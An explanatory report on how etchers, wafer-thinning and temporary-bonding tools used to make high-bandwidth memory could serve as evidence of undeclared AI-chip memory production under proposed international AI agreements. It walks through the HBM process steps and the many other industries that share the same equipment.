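# Silicon via etching, wafer thinning and temporary bonding tools as signs of AI-memory production

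## High-bandwidth memory and the problem of finding undeclared production

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory that sits beside the processor in nearly all advanced AI chips. It consists of several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, stacked into one block. Each layer is a die, a rectangle of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer. The upper layers, called core dies, store the data, and the bottom layer, called the base die, connects the stack to the processor. Metal-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between layers.

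The processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon or other material with very fine wiring. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM sits in separate packages on the circuit board and exchanges data with the processor over relatively narrow channels. The wiring on an interposer is much denser and shorter, so an HBM stack can exchange data over far more channels at once while using less power.

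AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they can often process data faster than memory supplies it, which leaves them idle, as *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) explains. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this mismatch the "memory wall" in 1994. The chip designer AMD and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix developed HBM to address it. SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in December 2013, and the first product to use one, a graphics processor for video games, came out in 2015. As AI models grew, AI chip designers came to treat HBM as a necessity. It now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and every major maker of such chips uses it, including Huawei.

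Three companies control 97% of HBM wafer production: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has begun making small quantities of the advanced HBM3E generation, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October 2026, CXMT planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. A month later, no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year*.

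The Huawei case illustrates how little an outsider can see. Huawei announced its "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. In early 2026, Grunewald and Akula could only suggest that CXMT might make it, or Huawei itself with collaborators. By November 2026 the memory was on the market, but no one had publicly identified the plant that made it. Huawei has broken no AI agreement by keeping quiet, but if an agreement required states to declare such plants, someone would have to find out where the memory was made.

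### What proposed agreements say about chip production

Several research groups have drafted or outlined international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of these agreements focus on hardware, because AI chips are physical, expensive and countable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins if all new chips are monitored; otherwise, the hidden stock can keep growing however thorough the first search was.

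A state can show inspectors a plant that exists, but to show that it has no secret plant it must supply a great deal of indirect evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that the problem is partly eased because computing power is finite, so the more of the world's chips a verifier can account for, the fewer remain for prohibited work. They concede in a footnote that secret production would make an inventory of known chips misleading. Even then, they argue, a verifier could roughly estimate how much might be missing, because the money and skilled people a country commits to its known plants are not available for secret ones.

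The proposals nevertheless express fair confidence that production can be monitored, because so few companies are involved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They recommend a registry of production sites, custody records for components as they move between firms, and inspections of fabs (chip factories) with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They think tracking critical equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production "for years". They also say that many verification approaches require secret chip production to be infeasible, but they do not examine this assumption closely and leave a fuller account of how to achieve it to other work.

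Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article VI would require monitoring from the fabrication of HBM and processors through testing, packaging and assembly. Production of AI chips would halt where tracking is not feasible. In their commentary, they suggest that HBM production be among the first things monitored, along with processor fabrication and the steps after it, because so few companies dominate HBM production.

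The draft also covers AI chip manufacturing equipment, which it defines as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. It gives etch and advanced-packaging equipment as examples and leaves the full list to an annex. Member states would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, to transfer such equipment to one another. The draft places no such restriction on transfers between members of equipment for other chips.

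That last distinction is hard to apply because plants that make motion sensors, power devices and image sensors for phone cameras also use the etchers, grinders and bonding systems that HBM requires. If the annex lists machines by type, the council will have to rule on sales to camera-chip makers. Listing them by intended use would require someone to establish that use, and the draft gives no method for doing so.

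### The machine everyone names, and the ones nobody analyses

When these works give an example of equipment worth tracking, they choose the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns and is made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Harack and colleagues suggest that a verifier could track these machines to identify every relevant fab, but they don't explore the supply chain deeply because others have. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list controlling equipment and materials as one way to implement a halt, and give EUV machines and silicon wafers as examples. They rate the technological readiness of this approach as medium, meaning that it still needs significant effort before anyone could use it in practice.

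Tracking EUV machines is a sensible way to find undeclared processor production, but it works much less well for memory. According to Grunewald and Akula, CXMT relies on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which it imported and stockpiled. Even a perfect register of the world's EUV machines might well contain no trace of China's HBM effort.

An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so a verifier who reliably controls either one can prevent most hidden production of AI chips. But tracking EUV machines may not be enough to control processors, because older lithography machines can also produce more advanced dies than their makers intended if the operator splits one pattern over several exposures. This causes more defects and slows output, which would deter a company more than a government. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary that may spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement,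 and they warn against assuming that states cannot do what companies avoid because of cost. A state might also hold processors that it made or bought before the agreement began, and that alone would make a second check, on memory, worth having.

A violation will also probably require less memory over time. Many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which an AI project could break the agreement and so needs oversight. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the threshold has to come down. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a training run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. If each processor used eight HBM stacks, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, the memory requirement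 would drop from 80,000 stacks to about 8,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and too complex. As the threshold falls, a covert fab could be smaller and simpler, which weakens control over fabs. They think tracking chip-manufacturing equipment as well as the chips would strengthen that control again. They do not consider the problem urgent, because a covert fab would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. The search for hidden data centres should therefore fail first.

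This is plausible for a factory built in secret, but less reassuring for an existing factory that changes what it makes. Memory companies have been moving capacity from standard DRAM to HBM for commercial reasons, and a plant that did the same in breach of an agreement would not put up a new building that satellites could photograph. The evidence would have to come from inside the plant or from its suppliers.

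None of these works, in discussing chip production, analyses the machines that etch vias, thin wafers or bond them temporarily to carriers. The draft agreement comes closest, with its general categories of etch and advanced-packaging equipment. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. So the idea that equipment could help reveal hidden production already exists in this group. The machines that turn DRAM into HBM are natural candidates for it, since today's HBM makers need vias and thin wafers whichever lithography they use.

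### Signatures, false alarms and missed detections

A signature is an observable fact that is more likely if a site is making AI memory than if it is not. Hardly any signature will be proof on its own. A signature is stronger evidence the less often it appears at sites that make no AI memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten's work on data centres illustrates how equipment is a stronger sign of a particular use when it is rare elsewhere. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 processors fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, typically an array of towers, which is a strong signature on so small a building. A data centre a tenth of that size lacks this signature because it can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found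 on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A deep silicon etcher on its own is more like the chiller than the cooling tower, because it is also used to make other products.

A verifier can raise a false alarm about a plant that is not making AI memory, or fail to detect one that is (a missed detection). Koopmanschap and Barten report that a data-centre classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts of power capacity but missed all four below that size. An average over the whole sample would have hidden the method's complete failure on small sites, which are the ones an evader would choose.

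False alarms can outnumber correct ones when innocent sites greatly outnumber guilty ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 plants own a certain type of machine and two of them secretly make AI memory. A signature that appears at both, and at one in ten of the rest, will flag about twelve plants, roughly ten of them innocent. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which would spare some of the innocent plants but might also miss a guilty one.

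A missed detection leaves a hidden supply of memory in place, while a false alarm may send foreign inspectors into a plant full of trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect firms and their governments to resist even the mutual verification of advanced chip production. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have meant gathering information on the civilian biotechnology industry. Plants that make camera sensors and power devices could object on similar grounds, with some justification, because they have nothing to do with AI.

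### Three questions about a machine

Much of the confusion about dual-use equipment comes from treating three questions as one: whether a machine can make HBM, whether its owner bought it for HBM, and whether it is making HBM now.

What a machine can do, what it was bought for and what it is used for may all differ. An etcher at an image-sensor plant may be able to cut vias for HBM, although its owner bought it for sensors and uses it only for them. A memory company may buy a bonding system for an HBM line and leave it idle for a year because too few of the company's chips work. A grinder bought for power devices may end up thinning DRAM wafers for HBM after a resale or a change of plan.

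Each question also requires different evidence. The machine's specifications and configuration largely show what it can do. Orders, delivery addresses and the other equipment bought with it help show what the buyer intended, though a careful buyer can disguise all of these. Evidence of present use comes from the materials the machine consumes, its operating records and the wafers it processes. Most of that evidence is inside the plant, where a verifier has the least access, and a purchase record from three years ago is very weak evidence of present use.

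The evidence a verifier needs depends on the rule in force. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor facilities that are producing AI chips "or potentially producing" them. For that purpose it may be enough to show that a plant has machines able to make HBM, and an innocent plant monitored by mistake suffers mainly inconvenience. To support an accusation of undeclared production, the accuser also has to show that the machines are making HBM now, or did so recently, and that the state did not declare the output. The plant may be on no list, it may be listed as a maker of ordinary DRAM or sensors, or it may be a declared HBM plant that makes more than it reports. In the last case only the reported quantities are wrong, and every machine is where the verifier expects it to be.

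## From a DRAM wafer to a memory stack: the steps and the machines

An ordinary DRAM wafer goes through about 700 manufacturing steps. Turning it into HBM adds only about 19, according to *HBM*, an article by the American equipment maker Applied Materials. Ten of these steps build the vias and metal connections on the front of the wafer, and nine expose the vias and build connections on the back. After these steps, the manufacturer cuts up the wafer and stacks the dies.

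A memory company that converts a DRAM line to HBM therefore keeps nearly all its machines. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) lists what it must add: etchers to cut the vias, deposition and plating machines to fill them, grinders, temporary bonders and another etch step to expose the vias from the back, and more capacity for solder bumps. The machines for the vias are the main bottleneck in conversion, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as via capacity.

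Via capacity is only an upper limit on output. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's via capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year. Yet CXMT had not begun regular HBM production by late October 2026.

HBM makers use the via-middle order, according to slides from CIH Lab (2025). They cut and fill the vias after the transistors are in place but before the upper wiring goes on. One advantage is that the plant can insulate the vias at a higher temperature, while it is still working on the front of the wafer. Kumar (2012), in *Process Integration for 2.5D/3D*, a presentation for Applied Materials, gives a limit of 400 °C for work on the front and 200 °C for work on the back, when glue holds the wafer to a carrier.

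### Cutting the vias

The wafer enters this stage at its full thickness of about 775 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). A lithography machine prints the positions of the vias in a light-sensitive coating. A deep silicon etcher then cuts the holes, switching rapidly between a gas that removes silicon and one that protects the walls. The holes are blind, meaning they stop well short of the back of the wafer. If their depth varies, the plant will struggle to expose them all evenly later. Rough walls are also harder to coat.

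HBM vias are about 5 µm wide, and Applied Materials expects the next generation to shrink to 3 µm or less. In 2012, Kumar gave a depth of 50 µm for a 5 µm via, an aspect ratio of 10 to 1. CheePing Lee of the equipment maker Lam Research says in Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For Through-Silicon Vias* that the ratio has stayed near that level because HBM vias have become shallower as well as narrower. At 10 to 1, a 3 µm via would be 30 µm deep.

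*Innovative TSV Processing Is Critical to Enable the AI Era* (3D InCites, 2024), another account from Lam, says the aspect ratio rises as vias narrow to make room for more of them. That follows only if the depth stays the same, and in HBM the depth has been falling. The ratio may still rise in future, since An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, present a plating machine for vias narrower than 3 µm with aspect ratios above 10 to 1.

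SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 vias on a part measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A 300 mm wafer holds more than 400 dies of that size, so the etcher cuts more than eight million holes in it at once. Patel and colleagues put the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring vias, at around 40 µm. If all 20,000 vias were in a grid at that pitch, they would take up 32 square millimetres, nearly a quarter of the die. This helps explain why HBM stores so much less per square millimetre than ordinary DRAM.

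The number of vias depends heavily on the design. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix increased it almost sixfold in HBM3E by spreading power vias around the whole die. In *ISSCC 2026*, Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) mention both a doubling and a fourfold increase for Samsung's move from HBM3E to HBM4. A verifier therefore could not safely infer how many stacks a plant makes from how many vias it cuts.

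### Lining, filling and polishing the vias

The bare hole needs an insulating liner, usually of silicon dioxide, to keep current in the copper from leaking into the silicon. A chemical vapour deposition (CVD) machine forms the liner from reactive gases. It is hard to coat the bottom of a deep hole as thickly as the top. Thin spots leak current and may break down after long use. In Kumar's presentation, a liner 0.25 µm thick followed the walls of vias 100 µm deep almost perfectly.

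The next layer is a barrier of tantalum, titanium or one of their nitrides. It holds back copper atoms, which move easily through silicon and make circuits leak. A thin copper seed layer goes on top, because plating works only on a surface that conducts electricity.

A physical vapour deposition (PVD) machine usually lays down both metals by knocking atoms off a solid block. The atoms travel in fairly straight lines, so few reach the lower walls of a narrow hole. Any gap in the seed layer becomes a void in the copper plated over it. Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and coats deep holes more evenly, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that its low speed has kept the older machines in use.

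The wafer then goes into a plating bath, where an electric current deposits copper from a solution onto the seed. Without additives, the copper would grow fastest at the mouth of the hole and seal it before the inside was full. The additives slow growth near the top, so the hole fills from the bottom up. Ghekiere (2024), in *Mastering Copper TSV Fill Part 3 of 3*, divides the process into six phases, starting with wetting the inside of the hole. A void in the copper raises the via's electrical resistance, weakens it and may make the die fail. Crowded areas of the die layout also distort the current, which makes the copper uneven. An and Zhao's machine reshapes the electric field during plating to compensate.

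A furnace then heats the wafer. Copper expands more than silicon, so a hot via pushes up out of its hole, an effect called copper pumping. Heating the wafer now makes much of this movement happen before the wiring above the via is built, when there is nothing there to crack.

Plating also leaves a layer of excess copper over the whole wafer. A chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP) machine removes it by pressing the wafer against a moving pad wetted with an abrasive, reactive liquid. Stopping too early leaves copper connecting vias that should be separate, while polishing too long wears the soft copper into shallow dishes and thins the insulation around them. Kumar aimed to lose less than 10 nanometres of this insulation. An and Zhao note that packaging involves thicker films and longer polishing than ordinary chipmaking. A DRAM plant that already owns many polishers may therefore have to buy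 more.

Deposition, plating and polishing machines are weak evidence of AI-memory production, because any plant that makes chips with copper wiring has them. Their configuration may be stronger evidence. Kumar lists special chambers for via liners and via seed layers, which fit the same Applied Materials platforms as the chambers for standard films. A customs record that names only the platform would not show which chambers a machine has, but a parts list might.

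### Thinning the wafer and finishing its back

The wafer now returns to the ordinary DRAM line, where lithography, etching and deposition machines build the upper wiring and connect it to the vias. Plating machines then add small solder-tipped bumps to the front. Optical inspection machines check the bumps, because bumps of uneven height leave some connections open when the dies are stacked, and misshapen ones can touch their neighbours.

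Before thinning, a saw cuts a step into the rim of the wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* explains that the rim is rounded, so grinding would otherwise leave it with a sharp, fragile edge. A temporary bonder then glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier of glass or silicon. Any unevenness in the glue makes the thinned wafer uneven too. A grinder removes most of the silicon but stops about 10 µm short of the vias, because copper from an exposed via would contaminate the grinding wheel and the wafers ground after it. A polisher smooths the surface, and a plasma etcher then performs the reveal etch, which leaves the ends of the vias sticking out of the silicon. Some vias may stay buried if the silicon is uneven.

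The back of the wafer then needs its own insulation, deposited at temperatures the glue can survive. A CVD machine deposits silicon nitride and a thicker layer of silicon dioxide over the protruding vias, and a polisher grinds the bumps in this layer flat until the copper shows. The nitride marks where polishing should stop. Polishing can snap the exposed via ends if the insulation does not support them, and a poorly balanced film can bend the wafer. Makers also use this effect deliberately. An and Zhao describe films whose stress counteracts the warping of very thin dies.

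PVD and plating machines add metal pads to the back, where the next die's bumps will sit. A debonder releases the wafer from its carrier onto a film frame, a ring with adhesive tape stretched across it. Losses at this step usually come from broken wafers and leftover glue, according to *Thin-Wafer Handling with a Heat-Spreader Wafer for 2.5D/3D IC Integration*, by Lau, Chien and colleagues. A dicing machine then cuts the wafer into dies, whose edges can chip.

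Different companies can carry out different parts of this sequence. The packaging firm Amkor (2018) states that it receives 300 mm foundry wafers with blind vias already in them and does the carrier bonding, thinning, reveal and backside metal itself. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues described a similar split in Huawei's HBM effort, with the chipmaker XMC producing the wafers and the packaging company SJSemi handling the rest, both at research scale. That does not establish who makes the memory Huawei now sells. But a verifier who looks for a single plant with every machine could miss production that is split between two plants.

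### Stacking and testing

The base dies usually stay together in an uncut wafer while a machine stacks the core dies on top of them. SK Hynix's stacking bonders place all the dies and melt the solder in one batch, while Samsung's and Micron's press and heat each layer in turn. Hybrid bonding would join the copper pads directly, without solder, but makers postponed it for HBM4, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*.

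Base dies also need vias, and a company other than the memory maker may produce the dies. According to Ahmad and colleagues, memory makers used the same DRAM process for base and core dies through HBM3E, but Samsung and SK Hynix now use logic processes for the HBM4 base die, and SK Hynix has the foundry TSMC make its HBM4 base dies. The top core die needs no vias and has bumps on only one side, so in a 12-layer stack, one of the twelve core dies skips most of the extra steps.

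Yield falls as stacks get taller. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks do. Patel and colleagues use this kind of calculation but warn that it overestimates the yield of tall stacks, because small tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many. Makers therefore test dies before stacking them and test each finished stack before mounting it on an expensive interposer.

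### Why more layers need thinner dies

JEDEC, the industry's standards body, limits the height of a stack. TrendForce (2026) reports that the limit was 720 µm through HBM3E and is 775 µm for HBM4, with 825 to 900 µm under discussion for later 20-layer stacks. The limit exists because the memory has to be level with the processor beside it, and 775 µm is the standard thickness of a silicon wafer.

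SK Hynix has kept to the limit by thinning the dies. Its 12-layer HBM3 is as tall as the 8-layer version, with dies 40% thinner and gaps 13% narrower, according to SK Hynix. The thinner dies are about 30 µm thick (KED Global, *SK Hynix unveils industry’s slimmest 12-layer, 24 GB HBM3 chip*), so the earlier ones must have been about 50 µm. The company made the same 40% cut when it went from 8 to 12 layers of HBM3E. Samsung has also thinned its dies. TechInsights found in a teardown that Samsung's 12-layer HBM3 has thinner dies than its HBM2E (*Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*). Samsung's HBM3E dies are thinner still, according to TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

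A simple calculation shows why. A stack with N core layers contains a base die, a thick top die, N − 1 thin core dies and N joints. The thickness left for each thin die is

(height limit − base die − top die − N × joint) ÷ (N − 1).

Suppose the base die is 60 µm thick, the top die 150 µm and each joint 15 µm. These are round numbers, chosen so that the result for 12-layer HBM3 matches SK Hynix's 30 µm. With a height limit of 720 µm, an 8-layer stack has 390 µm left for its seven thin dies, or about 56 µm each. A 12-layer stack has 330 µm left for eleven thin dies, or 30 µm each.

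| Generation and core layers | Height limit (µm) | Reported thickness of core dies | Calculated (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, 8 | 720 | Samsung's thicker than in its 12-layer HBM3 (TechInsights) | 56 |
| HBM3, 8 | 720 | About 50 µm, implied by the 40% cut | 56 |
| HBM3, 12 | 720 | About 30 µm (KED Global) | 30 |
| HBM3E, 8 | 720 | About 1.7 times the 12-layer die, implied by the 40% cut | 56 |
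| HBM3E, 12 | 720 | 40% thinner than with 8 layers (SK Hynix) | 30 |
| HBM4, 12 | 775 | Within a typical HBM range of 30 to 50 µm (TrendForce) | 35 |
| HBM4, 16 | 775 | No separate figure | 22 |

In a 16-layer stack, shortening the joints from 15 to 10 µm allows each die to be 27 µm thick instead of 22 µm, which is why makers work on joint height and die thickness together. For its 16-layer HBM3E, SK Hynix roughly halved die thickness, gap height and bump spacing, according to ServeTheHome. Removing the joints, as hybrid bonding nearly does, would allow 20 layers of about 30 µm each within 775 µm.

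Core dies will not necessarily get thinner with every product. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Explores New HBM4 Packaging* (2026) describes tests of HBM4 stacks in which some upper dies are thicker than before and the gaps between dies are narrower. An inspector who finds DRAM wafers ground to 30 µm has good reason to ask about HBM, but wafers of 50 µm would not rule out HBM.

### Interposers and vias made last

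A silicon interposer goes through nearly the same steps on the same equipment. It often has no transistors, so the plant can cut the vias at the start. These vias are larger than memory vias. Kumar gave 10 µm by 100 µm in 2012, and Semiconductor Engineering describes 11 µm by 110 µm as perhaps the most common size. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports vias 10 µm wide and 126 µm deep in a recent interposer from the optical-chip company Lightmatter. Interposer vias have thus hardly changed in fourteen years, while memory vias have shrunk. Their aspect ratio is still about 10 to 1, so an etcher that cuts one could probably cut the other with a different recipe.

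Interposer and HBM plants differ more clearly in their use of carriers. In the conventional interposer process that Lau and colleagues describe, the plant glues each wafer to one carrier to finish its back and then to a second while it attaches the chips. TSMC has also developed a method that needs no carrier, because it attaches the chips first and covers them with a moulding compound stiff enough to support the interposer during grinding. An interposer plant may bond each wafer temporarily twice, once or never, so the ratio of temporary bonders to etchers would not reliably distinguish it from an HBM plant. Because interposers go into the same AI chips as HBM, an interposer plant may interest a verifier even if it makes no memory.

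In via-last production, the plant thins a finished wafer first and then etches from the back until it reaches the existing wiring. There are no buried vias to expose, so Kumar's sequence has no reveal etch. It adds a step in which an etcher opens the liner at the bottom of each hole so that the copper can touch the wiring. The holes are usually shallow for their width. *Through Silicon Via (TSV) for Silicon Package* gives an aspect ratio below 2 for via-last and above 7 for via-middle.

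Image sensors were among the first products with vias, and their makers use via-last. Semiconductor Engineering describes sensor vias tens to hundreds of micrometres across, far too large for HBM. The same article reports that Sony researchers have built three-wafer stacks with vias 6 µm apart, several times closer than in HBM. Via size may distinguish an older sensor line from a memory line, but it will be less useful for the newest sensor lines.

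Memory production could also move away from the standard sequence. At the VLSI Symposium (2026), SAIMEMORY researchers presented a stack of eight DRAM layers on a logic layer. They bonded whole wafers together, thinned the silicon in each DRAM layer to about 3 µm and made 13,700 vias per die through the stack. Kawano, Wang and colleagues (2021) pursued a similar idea in *One-step TSV process development for 4-layer wafer stacked DRAM* to avoid the cost of bumps, temporary bonding and die-by-die stacking. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung has stacked four memory dies with copper posts beside the silicon and no vias, although it designed that memory for phones. None of these designs is a substitute for HBM in volume today, but a state that hides production need not follow SK Hynix's process, and a list of suspicious machines based on today's HBM plants could become outdated.

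### Which machines also serve other products

Owning one of each machine is weak evidence of production. A research centre at Tohoku University in Japan has deep etchers, liner deposition, sputtering and plating machines, a grinder, and temporary bonding and debonding equipment, according to GINTI's *200mm/300mm Silicon-Based TSV Fab Process Modules*. Applied Materials runs nearly 100 tools in its packaging laboratory in Singapore, including a complete via and bump line. Both sites do research, but a verifier who looked only for the right types of machine would flag them.

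Records from Western suppliers would also miss some buyers. Applied Materials says its equipment serves about three quarters of the steps that HBM adds, but Chinese firms now offer much of the equipment for those steps. NAURA sells deep silicon etchers, deposition machines and plating equipment, and U-Precision sells polishers, thinning machines and dicing tools, according to TrendForce's *HBM Etching Equipment Said to Enter a Super Cycle* (2026).

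| Step | Machine class | Other products that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting vias | Deep silicon etcher | Motion sensors, image sensors, interposers |
| Liner and backside insulation | CVD machine | Nearly all chips |
| Barrier and seed layers | PVD machine | Nearly all chips with metal wiring |
| Copper filling, bumps and pads | Plating machine | Processors, interposers, many chip packages |
| Heating the copper | Annealing furnace | Nearly all chips |
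| Polishing copper, silicon and insulation | CMP machine | Advanced processors and memory, interposers |
| Upper wiring | Lithography, etching and deposition machines | All DRAM |
| Trimming the rim and dicing | Saw or other dicing machine | Nearly all chips (dicing), other thinned wafers (trimming) |
| Carrier bonding and release | Temporary bonder and debonder | Interposers, power devices, other thin-wafer packages |
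| Thinning | Grinder | Power devices, image sensors, ordinary memory |
| Reveal etch | Plasma etcher | Interposers and other stacked chips |
| Stacking | Reflow or thermocompression equipment | Processors and other advanced packages |
| Testing | Wafer prober and memory tester | Ordinary DRAM |

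## Deep silicon etchers and their other users

A DRAM plant that converts to HBM has to buy deep silicon etchers, because it has little use for them in making ordinary memory. Other manufacturers also use these machines. The German company Bosch developed the standard etching process to make sensors, and makers of microphones, phone cameras and power devices have bought such etchers for years. To identify AI-memory production, a verifier therefore needs something more specific than the presence of an etcher, such as its speed, its wafer size or the pattern it cuts.

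### How the Bosch process cuts a hole

These etchers use a plasma, a gas in which an electric field has broken molecules into ions and reactive fragments. In a plasma of sulphur hexafluoride, free fluorine atoms react with silicon to form a gas, which removes the silicon. The fluorine etches in every direction, so alone it would widen a hole almost as fast as it deepened it. *Reduced etch lag and high aspect ratios by deep reactive ion etching* (2021) dates the solution to 1996 and credits two Bosch employees, Laermer and Schilp, who etched in short bursts and coated the walls between bursts.

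Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, set out the cycle in detail. The etcher first opens the silicon surface with a burst of sulphur hexafluoride and argon. It then repeats three steps:

1. It lets in a fluorocarbon gas, octafluorocyclobutane, which forms a thin polymer film on the walls and floor of the hole.
2. It switches to sulphur hexafluoride and pulls ions straight down onto the wafer. The ions strip the film from the floor but mostly miss the walls.
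3. It lets the fluorine etch the bare floor, which deepens the hole by less than a micrometre while the film protects the walls above.

During the third step, the fluorine also etches slightly sideways, below the edge of the film. Each cycle therefore leaves a shallow curved notch in the wall, called a scallop. Many sensors tolerate scallops, but a via needs a continuous liner, barrier and copper seed over every ridge. The Japanese equipment maker Samco warns in *Non-bosch process scallop-less DRIE* that the copper may peel away from a badly scalloped wall and let current leak. It also recommends rounded corners at the bottom of the hole, because sharp ones concentrate the electric field and can make the insulation break down.

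Etching also slows as the holes get deeper. Jia and colleagues at Purdue University and the memory maker Micron cut open etched samples and measured them. Their first recipe produced holes 7.1 to 7.8 µm deep after ten cycles (0.71 to 0.78 µm per cycle) and 38.9 to 46.6 µm deep after seventy (an average of 0.56 to 0.67 µm per cycle). Their second recipe slowed from 0.54–0.63 µm per cycle to 0.40–0.44 µm.

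Narrow features etch more slowly than wide ones on the same wafer and end up shallower, an effect called etch lag. In a narrow hole, more of the fluorine atoms react with the walls or drift back out before they reach the bottom, and more of the ions that arrive at a slight angle hit the walls. The gas that carries the silicon away also has more trouble escaping. A memory maker can avoid much of this lag by giving every via the same width, but a sensor maker often can't, since one design may combine fine gaps with broad openings.

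### Speed, shape and uniformity

A plant can speed up etching by lengthening the etch step, which removes more silicon for each change of gas but leaves deeper scallops. *Fiber positioning in microlens-fiber coupled integral field unit* (2020) describes a slow version of the process, used to make silicon plates that hold optical fibres in a telescope instrument. Each etch step lasts 10 seconds and the whole run takes about 150 minutes.

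HBM production requires much quicker cycles. At the depth per cycle of the first recipe Jia and colleagues tested, a hole 55 µm deep would take roughly 80 to 100 cycles. To finish it in eight minutes, each cycle would have to take five or six seconds, including both gas changes. That requires fast valves, powerful pumps and a plasma that settles almost at once.

Thicker coatings protect the walls better but take longer to deposit and to clear. If the ions leave some polymer on the floor, the silicon underneath remains as tiny needles. Stronger ion bombardment clears the floor but also wears away the mask, the patterned layer that protects the rest of the wafer. For reliable etching beyond 100 µm, *Reduced etch lag and high aspect ratios by deep reactive ion etching* recommends a silicon oxide mask, which must be patterned separately in another etcher. HBM vias are shallow enough not to need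 an oxide mask.

A production machine also has to cut identical holes across the whole wafer. The plasma usually differs in density between the centre and the edge, and ions tend to arrive at an angle near the edge. Samco's *Process Solutions for TSV-Based 3D IC Integration* treats control of this tilt as critical for vias. A one-degree tilt would move the bottom of a 55 µm deep hole sideways by nearly 1 µm, a fifth of the width of an HBM via.

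Other processes can cut deep holes without switching gases. Cryogenic etching, which chills the wafer far below freezing, leaves mirror-smooth walls. Samco also promotes a scallop-free process for vias. *Towards High Throughput Large Area Metalens Fabrication using UV-Nanoimprint lithography* (2020), a work on flat lenses, compares the options and finds that Bosch equipment is much easier to get access to, in research and in industry, and that almost every laboratory doing serious silicon etching has it. The Bosch process is therefore far too common to suggest HBM production, and a determined HBM maker might not need it.

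### What each industry etches

The table compares the holes and trenches that different products need. The figures for HBM, interposers and the older sensor vias come from the previous section. The other rows give rough engineering ranges for typical products, and individual designs may fall outside them.

| Feature | Width (µm) | Depth (µm) | Aspect ratio | Usual wafer diameter (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
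| HBM via | About 5 | About 50 | About 10 | 300 |
| Interposer via | 10–11 | 100–126 | 10–13 | 300 |
| Older image-sensor via | Tens to hundreds | Varies | Below 2 | 200 or 300 |
| Image-sensor isolation trench | 0.1–0.3 | 2–6 | 10–40 | 300 |
| Motion-sensor trench | 1–3 | 10–60 | 10–30 | 150 or 200 |
| Microphone cavity | 500–1,000 | 300–500 | Below 1 | 150 or 200 |
| Gate trench in a power transistor | 0.2–1 | 1–5 | 2–10 | 200 or 300 |
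| Deep trench in a high-voltage power transistor | 2–5 | 30–60 | 10–20 | 200 or 300 |
| Silicon capacitor | 0.5–2 | 10–50 | 10–50 | 200 or 300 |

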